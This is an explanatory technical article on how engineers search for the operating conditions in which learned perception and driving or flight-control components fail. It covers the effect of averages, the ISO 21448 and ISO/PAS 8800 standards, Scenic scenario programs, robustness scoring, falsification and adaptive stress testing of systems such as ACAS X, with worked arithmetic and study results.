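# Finding the operating conditions in which learned perception and control fail, and retraining for them

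## Why good average performance can hide dangerous conditions

Automated cars, some experimental aircraft and many robots use neural networks to interpret sensor data and decide how to move. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it by giving it many examples and adjusting those values until its outputs are close to the right answers, rather than by writing rules for things like what a pedestrian looks like. A part of a system that gets its behaviour from this kind of training is called a learned component.

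Some learned components are used for perception. An object detector takes a camera image and returns a box around each object it detects, with a label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. The rest of the software uses only the boxes whose scores pass a threshold. On an aircraft, a network can estimate from a camera image how far the plane is from the centreline of a taxiway.

Other learned components control. A driving policy turns what the car currently senses into steering, throttle and brake commands, or into a planned path. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the simplest way to train one, behaviour cloning. Developers record N moments of expert driving, each a situation together with the action that the expert took, and adjust the policy to make its average error as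 small as possible:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_N}{N}$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance between the policy's action and the expert's at the first recorded moment, $d_2$ is the distance at the second, and so on. On the road, a small steering error changes the next camera image, which the policy then uses to choose its next action.

A monitor is a separate check that runs during operation and signals when the system should stop relying on a learned component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example for hands-off motorway driving. At least five times a second, a module computes its confidence that the car is still on the kind of road the feature was built for. If that figure drops below 0.80, the system has 100 milliseconds to request a safe state, which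 means alerting the driver and slowing down in a controlled way. The slowing down is a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour that takes over after an alarm. Monitors also perform poorly in some conditions, which is a concern in the open US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system in poor visibility.

Engineers describe operating conditions as scenarios. A scenario describes a situation over time, including the place, the weather, the other actors and what they do. An example is "A child steps out from behind a parked van on a wet street at dusk while the car approaches at 40 km/h." A scenario space is the set of all scenarios produced by varying chosen parameters within stated ranges, such as the car's speed from 20 to 60 km/h and the sun's position from the horizon to overhead.

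The number of possible operating conditions grows quickly as more features are considered. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) lists only six features of a stop-sign detector's surroundings: four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, without accounting for motion.

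The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to operate, such as divided motorways by day and night in any weather except heavy snow. A failure region is a part of the scenario space in which failures are much more frequent than elsewhere. For a pedestrian detector, it might be every scenario with the sun straight ahead and less than ten degrees above the horizon. The car will routinely drive into a failure region that lies inside the ODD, and it has to detect and avoid one that lies outside.

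"Failure" can mean either a component error or a system failure. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame has made a component error, which often causes no harm because the detector finds the same pedestrian a moment later. A collision is a system failure, in which the vehicle as a whole violates a safety requirement.

### The arithmetic of averages

Take a detector that finds 99% of pedestrians in normal frames and 60% in frames with low sun, and let low sun make up 0.5% of all frames. If pedestrians are spread evenly over the frames, the overall score is

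$$0.995 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0.60 = 0.98805$$

or 98.8%. The weakness costs a fifth of a percentage point. A detector that found nobody at all in low sun would still score 98.5%, so no collapse in that condition, however complete, could pull the average below that figure.

The detector misses 40% of pedestrians in low-sun frames, compared with 1% in normal frames. Low-sun frames are only 0.5% of the total, but they account for about 17% of the missed pedestrians (0.005 × 0.40 = 0.002, compared with 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.00995 for normal frames). The average can also rise while performance in low sun gets worse. An update that raises the detection rate in normal frames from 99% to 99.3% and halves it in low-sun frames from 60% to 30% raises the overall rate from about 98.8% to 98.95%.

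A test of ordinary size may not reveal the problem either. Among 2,000 pedestrians, about ten would appear in low sun, and the detector would miss four of them, compared with about twenty misses in all other conditions. Chance alone shifts the total by about five in either direction, which could hide the four low-sun misses. Training also gives rare conditions little weight, because the behaviour-cloning formula above is an average, and a condition that makes up 0.5% of the recording supplies 0.5% of the terms in the sum.

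The invented 60% is plausible. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, without further training, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored each with mean average precision, a measure that counts both missed objects and false detections. At night the score fell by as much as 62.9% relative to clear weather. Scores fell most for buses and least for cars. The test is harsh because commercial developers do train on night images. The bad-weather images also came from a separate dataset, so some of the fall may reflect unfamiliar cameras and streets. Still, the results show that a clear-weather score can greatly overstate how well a detector works in other conditions.

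Statistical guarantees can hide a weak condition in the same way. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes choosing a detector's confidence threshold so that it misses at most 20% of objects. With one threshold for all weather, the detector exceeded that limit in fog. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept it within the limit but produced 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image, and a car could hardly drive at the upper end of that range.

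People cannot reliably guess which conditions a system handles worst. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a sign-detection system missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night, and did better in heavy snow than in clear weather. Some of the difference between day and night may come from undercounting missed signs at night, since the people who check the recordings also find distant signs harder to see in the dark. The highest miss rate among the road types was 1.16%, on motorways, where speeds are high and signs have to be read from far away.

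### Why more driving finds them slowly

Driving more does capture bad conditions, but only as often as they naturally occur. The traffic-sign recordings just mentioned cover more than 2,500 hours in 221,068 sequences, of which 27 have thunderstorms and one has hail. At that rate, collecting a hundred hail sequences would take about 250,000 hours, though a rate based on a single event is little better than a guess.

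To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in low sun, a developer needs it to detect about 300 low-sun pedestrians in a row, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. If only one pedestrian in 200 appears in low sun, the car must encounter about 60,000 pedestrians to collect those 300. Retraining changes the detector, so the count then starts again. Conditions that matter only in combination are even rarer. If low sun, a wet road and a half-hidden pedestrian occur independently in 0.5%, 5% and 2% of frames, all three occur together in one frame out of 200,000.

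Missed detections are also harder to notice than false alarms, which make the car brake and are recorded in the log. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". If the system misses a pedestrian, the recording looks like an empty road unless another sensor or a human reviewer detects the pedestrian afterwards.

Choosing which recorded frames to review can help find failures, but only in conditions that were recorded. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ranked 1,000 recorded driving frames by risk, giving points for features such as darkness, small pedestrians and people close to vehicles, and compared the 200 highest-ranked frames with 200 random ones. The detector had missed a pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of the first set and 34% of the second. Much of that gap arises because a frame counted only if it had a risk feature.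 Since 634 of the 1,000 frames had none, a random sample was unlikely to score much above 37%. The whole pool held only two night frames and three with glare, and the 200 highest-ranked frames included both night frames but none with glare. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, conclude that testing on every potential real situation is infeasible, and that developers should look for test data where the component is likely to be weak.

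Road driving still has one advantage over any planned search because it can reveal a condition that nobody thought to list.

### From search to caution

Instead of waiting for failures, developers can search for them, usually in simulation, where they can set the sun at five degrees as many times as they need. They then work out what the failures have in common and describe the range of conditions, such as "sun below ten degrees, ahead of the car, pedestrian in pale clothing", because a single failed run doesn't show how far the problem extends. They collect or generate images that match the description and retrain the detector on them. Next they recheck the detector on both those conditions and the old cases, since retraining can damage what used to work. A fix may also not hold on the road, as when Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software update. The runtime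 system handles any remaining weakness by slowing the car or handing over control when it meets those conditions. Developers then repeat the search on the new version.

### How the road-vehicle standards frame the task

Car makers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle that has no fault in the ordinary sense, but whose specification or technical ability falls short of the situation. It covers a working camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against the sun, while a different standard, ISO 26262, covers a camera with a broken wire. Both standards are voluntary. The first edition of ISO 21448, published in June 2022, is still current, but ISO lists it as "to be revised" and began studying a working draft of its successor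 on 3 July 2026.

ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to prevent or catch foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the system's limited accuracy is the "performance insufficiency" that the circumstance activated. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a simpler case, a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The narrow view causes no problem on a straight road. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead on a curve, which the radar detects late.

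Perception can fail under a combination of conditions. One experiment in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested a stop-sign detector in heavy cloud, moderate rain and fog, with the sun ten degrees below the horizon and the sign partly hidden. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop, and at that distance the detector's average confidence was close to zero, well below the required 0.75. A list of single triggering conditions can miss such combinations, which is one reason to search for failure regions across several parameters at once.

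ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers them as follows. The examples continue the low-sun case.

| Area | Developers know the scenario | Hazardous | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A pedestrian crosses at noon, as in many tests |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian crosses in low sun, after tests have exposed the weakness |
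| 3 | No | Yes | The same crossing, before anyone has tested it |
| 4 | No | No | An untested junction that the car would handle well |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. In the loop, a search moves scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2, and retraining, or restricting where the car may drive, moves them from Area 2 to Area 1. The software in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) flags an Area 3 scenario when a simulated layout makes a navigation system break a safety limit, although the scenario is then known and strictly belongs in Area 2. No search can show that Area 3 is empty, so the standard has developers estimate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios and compare it with a criterion set beforehand, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour.

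The standard leaves much of the method open. Sahu and Carlan complain that it requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on how to collect them. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 to AI components and fills part of that gap. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a planned series of full standards.

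The specification adds requirements to the loop. As Hawkins restates them, if an AI component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, its developers must record the weak parts and report the problem to the team responsible for the larger system. They must also manage their datasets so that they can add data when weaknesses appear after deployment. In the stop-sign example, the chosen detector kept its required precision only up to a certain level of haze, and one remedy is to renegotiate the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, any modified AI system needs fresh approval before it goes back into operation, so developers who retrain a detector on low-sun images cannot release it under the approval given to the earlier version.

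## Describing scenarios with parameters and scoring failure

Before searching for failures, developers have to decide which parameters to vary, over what ranges and with what probabilities, and what counts as a failure. These choices limit what the search can find. For example, if the sun is fixed high in the sky, the search won't find failures caused by low sun, however many simulations it runs.

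### Parameters, ranges and probabilities

For a car that must brake for a pedestrian, the parameters might be the car's speed (5 to 20 m/s), the pedestrian's distance (15 to 40 m) and the sun's elevation (0 to 30 degrees). These ranges bound the scenario space. *Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming* (Kim, 2023) distinguishes an abstract scenario, which is a distribution over many situations, from a concrete scenario, in which every value is fixed. Each simulation runs one concrete scenario.

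The right probabilities for a scenario's parameters depend on the purpose of the test. A developer who only wants to find failures can make low sun as common as they like, but the share of failed runs is then a poor estimate of the failure rate on the road. Suppose braking fails in 12% of runs with the sun below ten degrees and in 0.1% of all others. If the sun's elevation is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 30 degrees, a third of the runs have low sun and about 4.1% of all runs fail. On a road where only 0.5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun, the same car fails in about 0.16% of encounters.

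### A scene written as a short program

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language of that name for writing such distributions down. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, where a scene is an arrangement of objects at one moment. They argue that purely random placement is useless for this, because it produces cars that face sideways or overlap. Here is a short program for the pedestrian case, leaving out the opening line that loads the road map and the types of object:

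```
param sunElevation = Range(0, 30)
ego = Car
walker = Pedestrian offset by (Range(-2, 2), Range(15, 40))
require[0.8] (distance to walker) < 30
```

The first line picks a sun elevation between 0 and 30 degrees uniformly at random. The parameter's name has no meaning within Scenic, so the simulator needs code that uses the number to place the sun. The second line creates the car that carries the camera. It gives no position, so by default the car is at a random point on a road, facing along the traffic. The third line puts a pedestrian 15 to 40 metres ahead of the car and up to 2 metres to either side. The last line makes the pedestrian closer than 30 metres in at least 80% of scenes, compared with about 60% without it. Without the number in square brackets, the requirement would apply to every scene.

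Scenic enforces requirements by rejecting scenes that break them, which changes the probabilities of the remaining values. By default, it also rejects scenes in which objects overlap, lie outside the map or are out of the camera car's view.

A program can describe anything from "a car on the road" to one car at exact coordinates. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) suggests writing a system's whole operational design domain as one very general scenario. A developer can also start from a single known failure and add the command `mutate`, which randomly shifts objects' positions and headings, with default standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees. The 2020 version added behaviour over time. In one of Kim's examples, a badly parked car pulls out as the test car approaches, and the test car follows its lane until something comes within a set distance, then brakes.

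### Scoring a run

A simulation produces a record of positions and speeds over time, and the developer needs a rule that turns this record into a verdict. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". It also provides a robustness score, a number that says by what margin a run met a requirement or violated it. For "always keep distance above $d$", the score is

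$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \big(\text{distance}(t) - d\big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the run. The score is the smallest gap during the run, minus the required gap. It is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it violated it. A search can use the score to tell a near miss from a comfortable pass, which a plain pass or fail would not show.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar rules for scoring other requirements. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum, "not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. A car that never moves would score well on distance alone, so developers might add "and eventually reach the destination". But if one score is in metres and the other in metres per second, which one is lower depends on how the developer scales them.

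The wording of a rule matters too. Chang and colleagues compared their rules with human judgements about which of two driving trajectories was better. One rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. Checking only the car's centre instead changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs.

A definition of failure can also be too broad to be useful. In the same work, a run counted as a counterexample if it broke any rule, and the rules covered everything from collisions to passenger comfort. Under this definition, between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs were counterexamples, depending on the driving software and the set of scenarios. Chang and colleagues therefore rank the rules and weight each one by $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules with lower priority.

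### Emergency braking worked through

A car travels at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) towards a pedestrian who is standing in its lane. After the detector reports the pedestrian, 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes act, and the car then slows at 7 m/s². The distance it needs is

$$14 \times 0.3 + \frac{14^2}{2 \times 7} = 4.2 + 14 = 18.2 \text{ m}$$

Suppose the detector must spot the pedestrian at 40 metres, and the car as a whole must stay more than 2 metres from them.

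| Detection distance | Gap when the car stops | Robustness score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.8 m | +19.8 | No error |
| 25 m | 6.8 m | +4.8 | Component error, no system failure |
| 20 m | 1.8 m | −0.2 | System failure without a collision |
| 15 m | None | −2 | Collision at about 6.7 m/s |

Detection at 25 metres is 15 metres late but does not affect safety here. At 20 m/s the car would need 34.6 metres to stop, so the same late detection would cause a collision. Whether a component error matters therefore depends on the rest of the scenario.

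The score in the last row does not reflect how severe a collision is. Detection at 10 metres would also score −2, because the gap cannot fall below zero, even though the car would hit the pedestrian at 10.7 m/s. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the change in kinetic energy to score collisions.

The usual accuracy measures for detectors treat all errors equally. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring each error by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. The direction of an error also matters. According to *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), a car that underestimates the distance to an obstacle tends to stop safely, while one that overestimates it may hit the obstacle.

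A system can also fail with no perception error, and retraining the detector would not fix such failures. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners, programs that choose a car's path, the true positions of the objects in the cameras' view. One succeeded in 89.7% of test events and the other in 56.8%, where success meant that the car did not have an at-fault collision, drive off the road, break a rule or stall.

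### Searching for the errors that matter

Many component errors are harmless, so searching for all of them is wasteful. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) starts with the vehicle and works back to the images. Falsification means searching for a run that violates a requirement, and the paper's method is compositional because it analyses the learned component separately from the rest of the system.

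They tested a simulated emergency-braking system approaching a stationary car. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relied on a camera and an image classifier, a network that decides whether a picture contains a car. The starting speed ranged up to 40 mph and the starting distance up to 60 metres. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate the system with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and record which combinations of speed and distance are safe.
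2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Only there can the classifier's answer decide the outcome.
4. Generate images for those combinations and find ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the whole system with those images to see whether the errors cause a collision.

The first three steps need no images, which saves a great deal of work because a 1000 × 600 colour image has 1.8 million values. For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues varied only the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, against a fixed desert-road background.

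One of the classifiers tested, AlexNet, often missed cars in the middle of the road. With such an image, and with the simulation starting at 25 mph from 40 metres away, the robustness score was −24.60, which means a collision. (The simulated distance could go below zero, unlike in the example above.) At the same speed from 45 metres, a candidate error was harmless, with a score of +7.67. In another failing case, moving the other car from the middle of the road to one side let the classifier recognise it, and the score rose from −23.86 to +9.09. A second classifier missed a car 4.88 metres away, but this didn't affect the outcome because radar covers that distance.

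The method does not depend on the classifiers used, which are old. Its main assumption is that a classifier that is always wrong represents the worst case. This is reasonable for a yes-or-no answer about one obstacle, but less safe for a modern detector, which also reports positions and can be wrong intermittently.

Analysing the parts separately also helps after retraining. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines separate guarantees about perception, control and brakes into a guarantee that a car keeps its distance. If two guarantees each hold with at least 99% probability, both hold together with at least 98% probability. When developers change the detector, they can retest its guarantee and keep the others. Guarantees from simulation apply only to the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap to real driving for future work.

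### Failures that do not form a region

Some harmful errors are very hard to describe as a condition. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that seem minor by the usual measures but still make a planner fail. They tested two planners in the driving simulator CARLA, in five scenarios such as overtaking and turning left across traffic. They shifted, rotated or briefly removed other cars in the list of objects that the planner received, rather than generating images.

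They first tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors for each scenario. (A hundred collision-free runs only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%.) Their search then found failures in all five scenarios. In most cases the altered perception scored better than a real detector did on 99% of the recorded driving used for comparison. In one left turn, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a failure.

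Sadeghi and colleagues then made small random changes to these errors. The share that still caused a failure dropped quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. The harmful errors were therefore fairly isolated among harmless ones with similar perception scores.

This limits the idea of a failure region but does not contradict it. The failures are isolated in the space of perception errors, where each point is a sequence of shifts and missed detections. A failure region lies in the scenario space, whose axes are parameters such as sun elevation and distance. Low sun could make detection errors larger and more frequent, so that they match one of the harmful patterns more often. The failure rate would then be higher throughout the low-sun region, even though no two failures involved the same errors. Dreossi and colleagues found clusters of failures when they varied scene features.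 In a second test, a network that had to recognise cows on the road failed on a group of similar images, as well as on an isolated one.

The study held each scenario fixed, so it cannot show whether failures cluster by condition. It does show that a developer should test the conditions around a failure before assuming that they fail too. Isolated errors may still matter in total because there could be very many of them, and Sadeghi and colleagues say that their combined probability cannot be computed in practice. Where no condition describes the failures, improving the planner may help more than collecting images. Some of the errors that Sadeghi and colleagues found gradually misled the software that tracks objects from one frame to the next, a weakness engineers can address directly.

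### What a parameter list leaves out

A list of parameters includes only things that somebody thought of and that the simulator can vary. Scenic mainly describes where things are and leaves their appearance to the simulator. In the video game that Fremont and colleagues used to produce images, a program could change a car's colour but not the shape of its model.

Kim lists other gaps between simulation and reality, including those in tyre friction, air drag, the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians, and sensor data. These gaps can produce failures in simulation that never happen on the road, or hide ones that do.

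A list can also miss links between parameters. Rain makes a pedestrian harder to see and the road more slippery, but a simulation may change only the image. If rain keeps the car from detecting the pedestrian until they are 25 metres apart, the braking example still gives a safe score of +4.8 when the road's grip is unchanged. If the wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 28.7 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 5.4 m/s.

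## Searching for failures in simulation

Once developers have a scenario space and a score, a program can search for failures. In every method below, the program repeatedly picks a concrete scenario, simulates it and records the result. The methods differ in how they pick the next scenario and in what they return, which may be a failure rate, a single failure or a varied collection of failures.

### Random and evenly spread samples

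Random sampling needs a simulator, the parameter ranges and their probabilities. Each iteration draws one scenario at random and records whether the run failed. If $k$ of $n$ runs fail, the estimated failure probability is $k/n$. Engineers call this Monte Carlo sampling. Its accuracy doesn't depend on how many parameters the scenario has, but it depends heavily on how rare failures are. The typical error, as a fraction of the true probability $p$, is

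$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

An error of 10% therefore requires $np = 100$, or about a hundred observed failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, that means ten million runs, which take 231 days on one computer at two seconds each. (Being within 10% with 95% confidence takes almost four times as many.)

To find failures rather than count them, a developer can spread the samples evenly. Random points form clusters and leave gaps. If failures occupy a tenth of the range of each of three parameters, they fill 0.1% of the space, and 1,000 random points will all miss them 37% of the time. A Halton sequence fills the gaps systematically. For one parameter, it begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, so for sun elevations from 0 to 30 degrees the first values are 15, 7.5, 22.5, 3.75 and 18.75 degrees. The other parameters use sequences built from thirds, fifths and so on, which keeps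 the parameters from rising and falling together.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, used a Halton sequence to test car detectors. Their picture generator combines a road image with a car image. In their main example, three numbers between 0 and 1 set the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's contrast. The generator shrinks the car towards the road's vanishing point as the distance grows. Each iteration picks the numbers, makes the picture, runs the detector and stores the result.

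One experiment tested two detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, on 1,000 synthetic pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. It recorded each detector's confidence and how well its box matched the car's true outline. SqueezeDet did well in general but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO got worse with distance and had a blind area on the far left. Plotting the results on the road image made both areas easy to see. Because the experiment used only one car and one background, the results don't show whether the detectors are weak at those positions in general or only in this scene.

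Even coverage soon becomes unaffordable as developers add parameters: ten values for each of ten parameters make ten billion combinations.

### Lowering the robustness score

An optimiser searches the parameter ranges for the scenario with the lowest robustness score, using the scores of earlier runs to choose the next one. If the braking car scores +4.8 with the sun at 12 degrees and +3.1 at 10 degrees, a sensible next try is 8 degrees.

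*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) names two standard optimisers for this search. Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current scenario and keeps the change if the score falls. Early on it also keeps some changes that raise the score, which helps it escape local minima. Nelder–Mead keeps a small set of scenarios and repeatedly moves the one with the highest score to the opposite side of the others.

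Evolutionary search uses a larger population, perhaps 50 scenarios. In each generation it discards the scenarios with the highest scores and replaces them with combinations of the rest, for example taking the car's speed from one and the sun's position from another, with a few random changes. It works well for choices that have no natural order, such as the type of vehicle ahead, but it needs many simulations.

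Bayesian optimisation tries to need fewer. After each run it updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of any untested scenario $u$. The prediction has a mean $\mu(u)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(u)$, which grows with distance from the scenarios already tested. Dreossi and colleagues choose the next scenario by minimising

$$\mu(u) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(u)$$

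where $\beta$ sets how much the search values uncertainty. Suppose $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$. A scenario with a predicted score of +4 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 4 − 2 = 2. One with a predicted score of +7 and a standard deviation of 4 gets 7 − 8 = −1, so the search runs it first, even though its predicted score is higher. The output is a set of low-scoring scenarios and a rough map of the score across the space. The calculation becomes slow after thousands of runs, and it assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. The 1,000-picture experiment used the Halton sequence, so it gives no measure of how much Bayesian optimisation saves.

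All these optimisers struggle where changing the conditions doesn't change the score. If the detector spots the pedestrian at 40 metres whenever the sun is above ten degrees, all of those runs score +19.8, so the scores don't guide the search towards a lower sun. A neural network's output can also change abruptly from one image to a nearly identical one.

Runs that almost fail are more informative than runs that never come close. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents *Foresee*, a method that looks for near misses in runs that ended safely and then makes small changes to the simulation around those moments. These changes turned many of the near misses into failures.

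The lowest score may also belong to a failure that hardly matters. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause a collision that no software could avoid. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also objects that many searches for the worst case rely on stand-in measures of danger that are not accurate enough to reproduce real failure situations.

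### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. It needs a simulator and a probability model of the disturbances, which are the random factors that affect the system, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. Unlike the optimisers above, it treats a run as a sequence of steps.

At each step the simulation is in some state $s$, the search chooses a disturbance $x$, and the simulator moves to the next state. The aim is to find the sequence of disturbances with the highest combined probability among those that end in failure:

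$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the final state is a failure}$$

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

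Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure. This distance guides the search until it finds a failure. If the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, the search first finds a failure and then looks for more likely ways to reach one. The search uses log probabilities because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway if four sideways gusts add up to 4 standard deviations. If the gusts are normally distributed, a gust of $z$ standard deviations adds $-z^2/2$ to the reward, apart from a constant. One gust of 4 followed by three of zero adds −8, while four gusts of 1 add −2. The four equal gusts are about 400 times ($e^6$) as likely, so the search favors them.

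Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X uses stored, precomputed decisions rather than a neural network, but the search does not depend on how a system works inside. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, so the testers could not read or set its internal state. Instead, they had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

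Their algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each branch is a seed. An iteration has four parts:

1. Follow existing branches, choosing at each fork the one with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$. $Q$ is the branch's average reward so far, $N$ counts visits to the fork, $n$ counts visits to the branch and $c$ sets how much the search explores.
2. Add a new point to the tree.
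3. Finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the values of the branches used.

There are far too many possible seeds to try, so the search limits how many new branches it adds and returns to promising existing ones. With the settings used, a fork visited 100 times has about 25 branches.

The testers defined a near-collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near-collision in 18. Plain Monte Carlo sampling found none in the same computing time. The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These are not accident rates, because the aircraft started on conflicting courses and the search chose the pilots' manoeuvres.

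Some of the failures had clear causes. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond to the first instruction, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In some cases with three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages about who should climb. The ACAS X developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

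Other failures depended on pilots initially flying against the instruction or suddenly accelerating towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these sudden manoeuvres even rarer in reality than their model implied, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots cautious. A search for the most likely failure can therefore return an unrealistic one if its probability model is inaccurate.

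The method can also compare two systems by running them side by side to search for cases in which only one fails. A search of 2,700 starting situations, which kept the ten best runs from each, found 28 runs in which ACAS X had a near-collision and the older system, TCAS, did not. The reverse search found 39 runs in which only TCAS had one. A developer could use the same comparison to look for scenarios in which a retrained detector fails and its predecessor does not.

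### Stress testing a perception system

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues applied the method to perception from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. They took 123 recordings of real driving in clear weather, each 20 seconds long, and added simulated rain. The rain model removes some points, shifts others and creates false ones where the laser hits a drop. The search chose the rain rate and the random effects at each step. They counted it as a failure when the software lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres or predicted a final position more than 15 metres off.

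A simpler trial on one vehicle shows why the order of events matters. The only disturbance was the removal of LiDAR points, each with a probability of 0.1. Every extra point removed makes the disturbance nine times less likely (0.1/0.9), so the most likely failure removes the fewest points. The search removed 15 points, all at the third step. The detector then output a heading that was almost backwards, and the software predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. A comparison method that attacked the detector separately at every step removed 112 points.

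The larger experiment gave these results:

| Test | Recordings with a failure, stress testing | Recordings with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, 20–40 mm/h | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Lighter rain, 5–15 mm/h | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Lighter rain, prediction failures only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

Stress testing and random search ran for the same number of iterations, but stress testing took 90 minutes per recording and random search took 60. Some of stress testing's advantage in lighter rain may therefore come from the extra time. The attack on the detector found failures in 69.1% of recordings, more than either method. However, it removed about 8% of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with 0.04% for stress testing in heavy rain. Delecki and colleagues consider such concentrated losses unlikely on a real road.

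These are component errors. In one case, the rain made a car that was accelerating straight ahead appear to be turning into the test car's lane, which could cause needless hard braking. Because the experiment used fixed recordings, it could not show how the test car would have reacted.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to maritime systems, where the disturbances can include weather loads and sensor noise.

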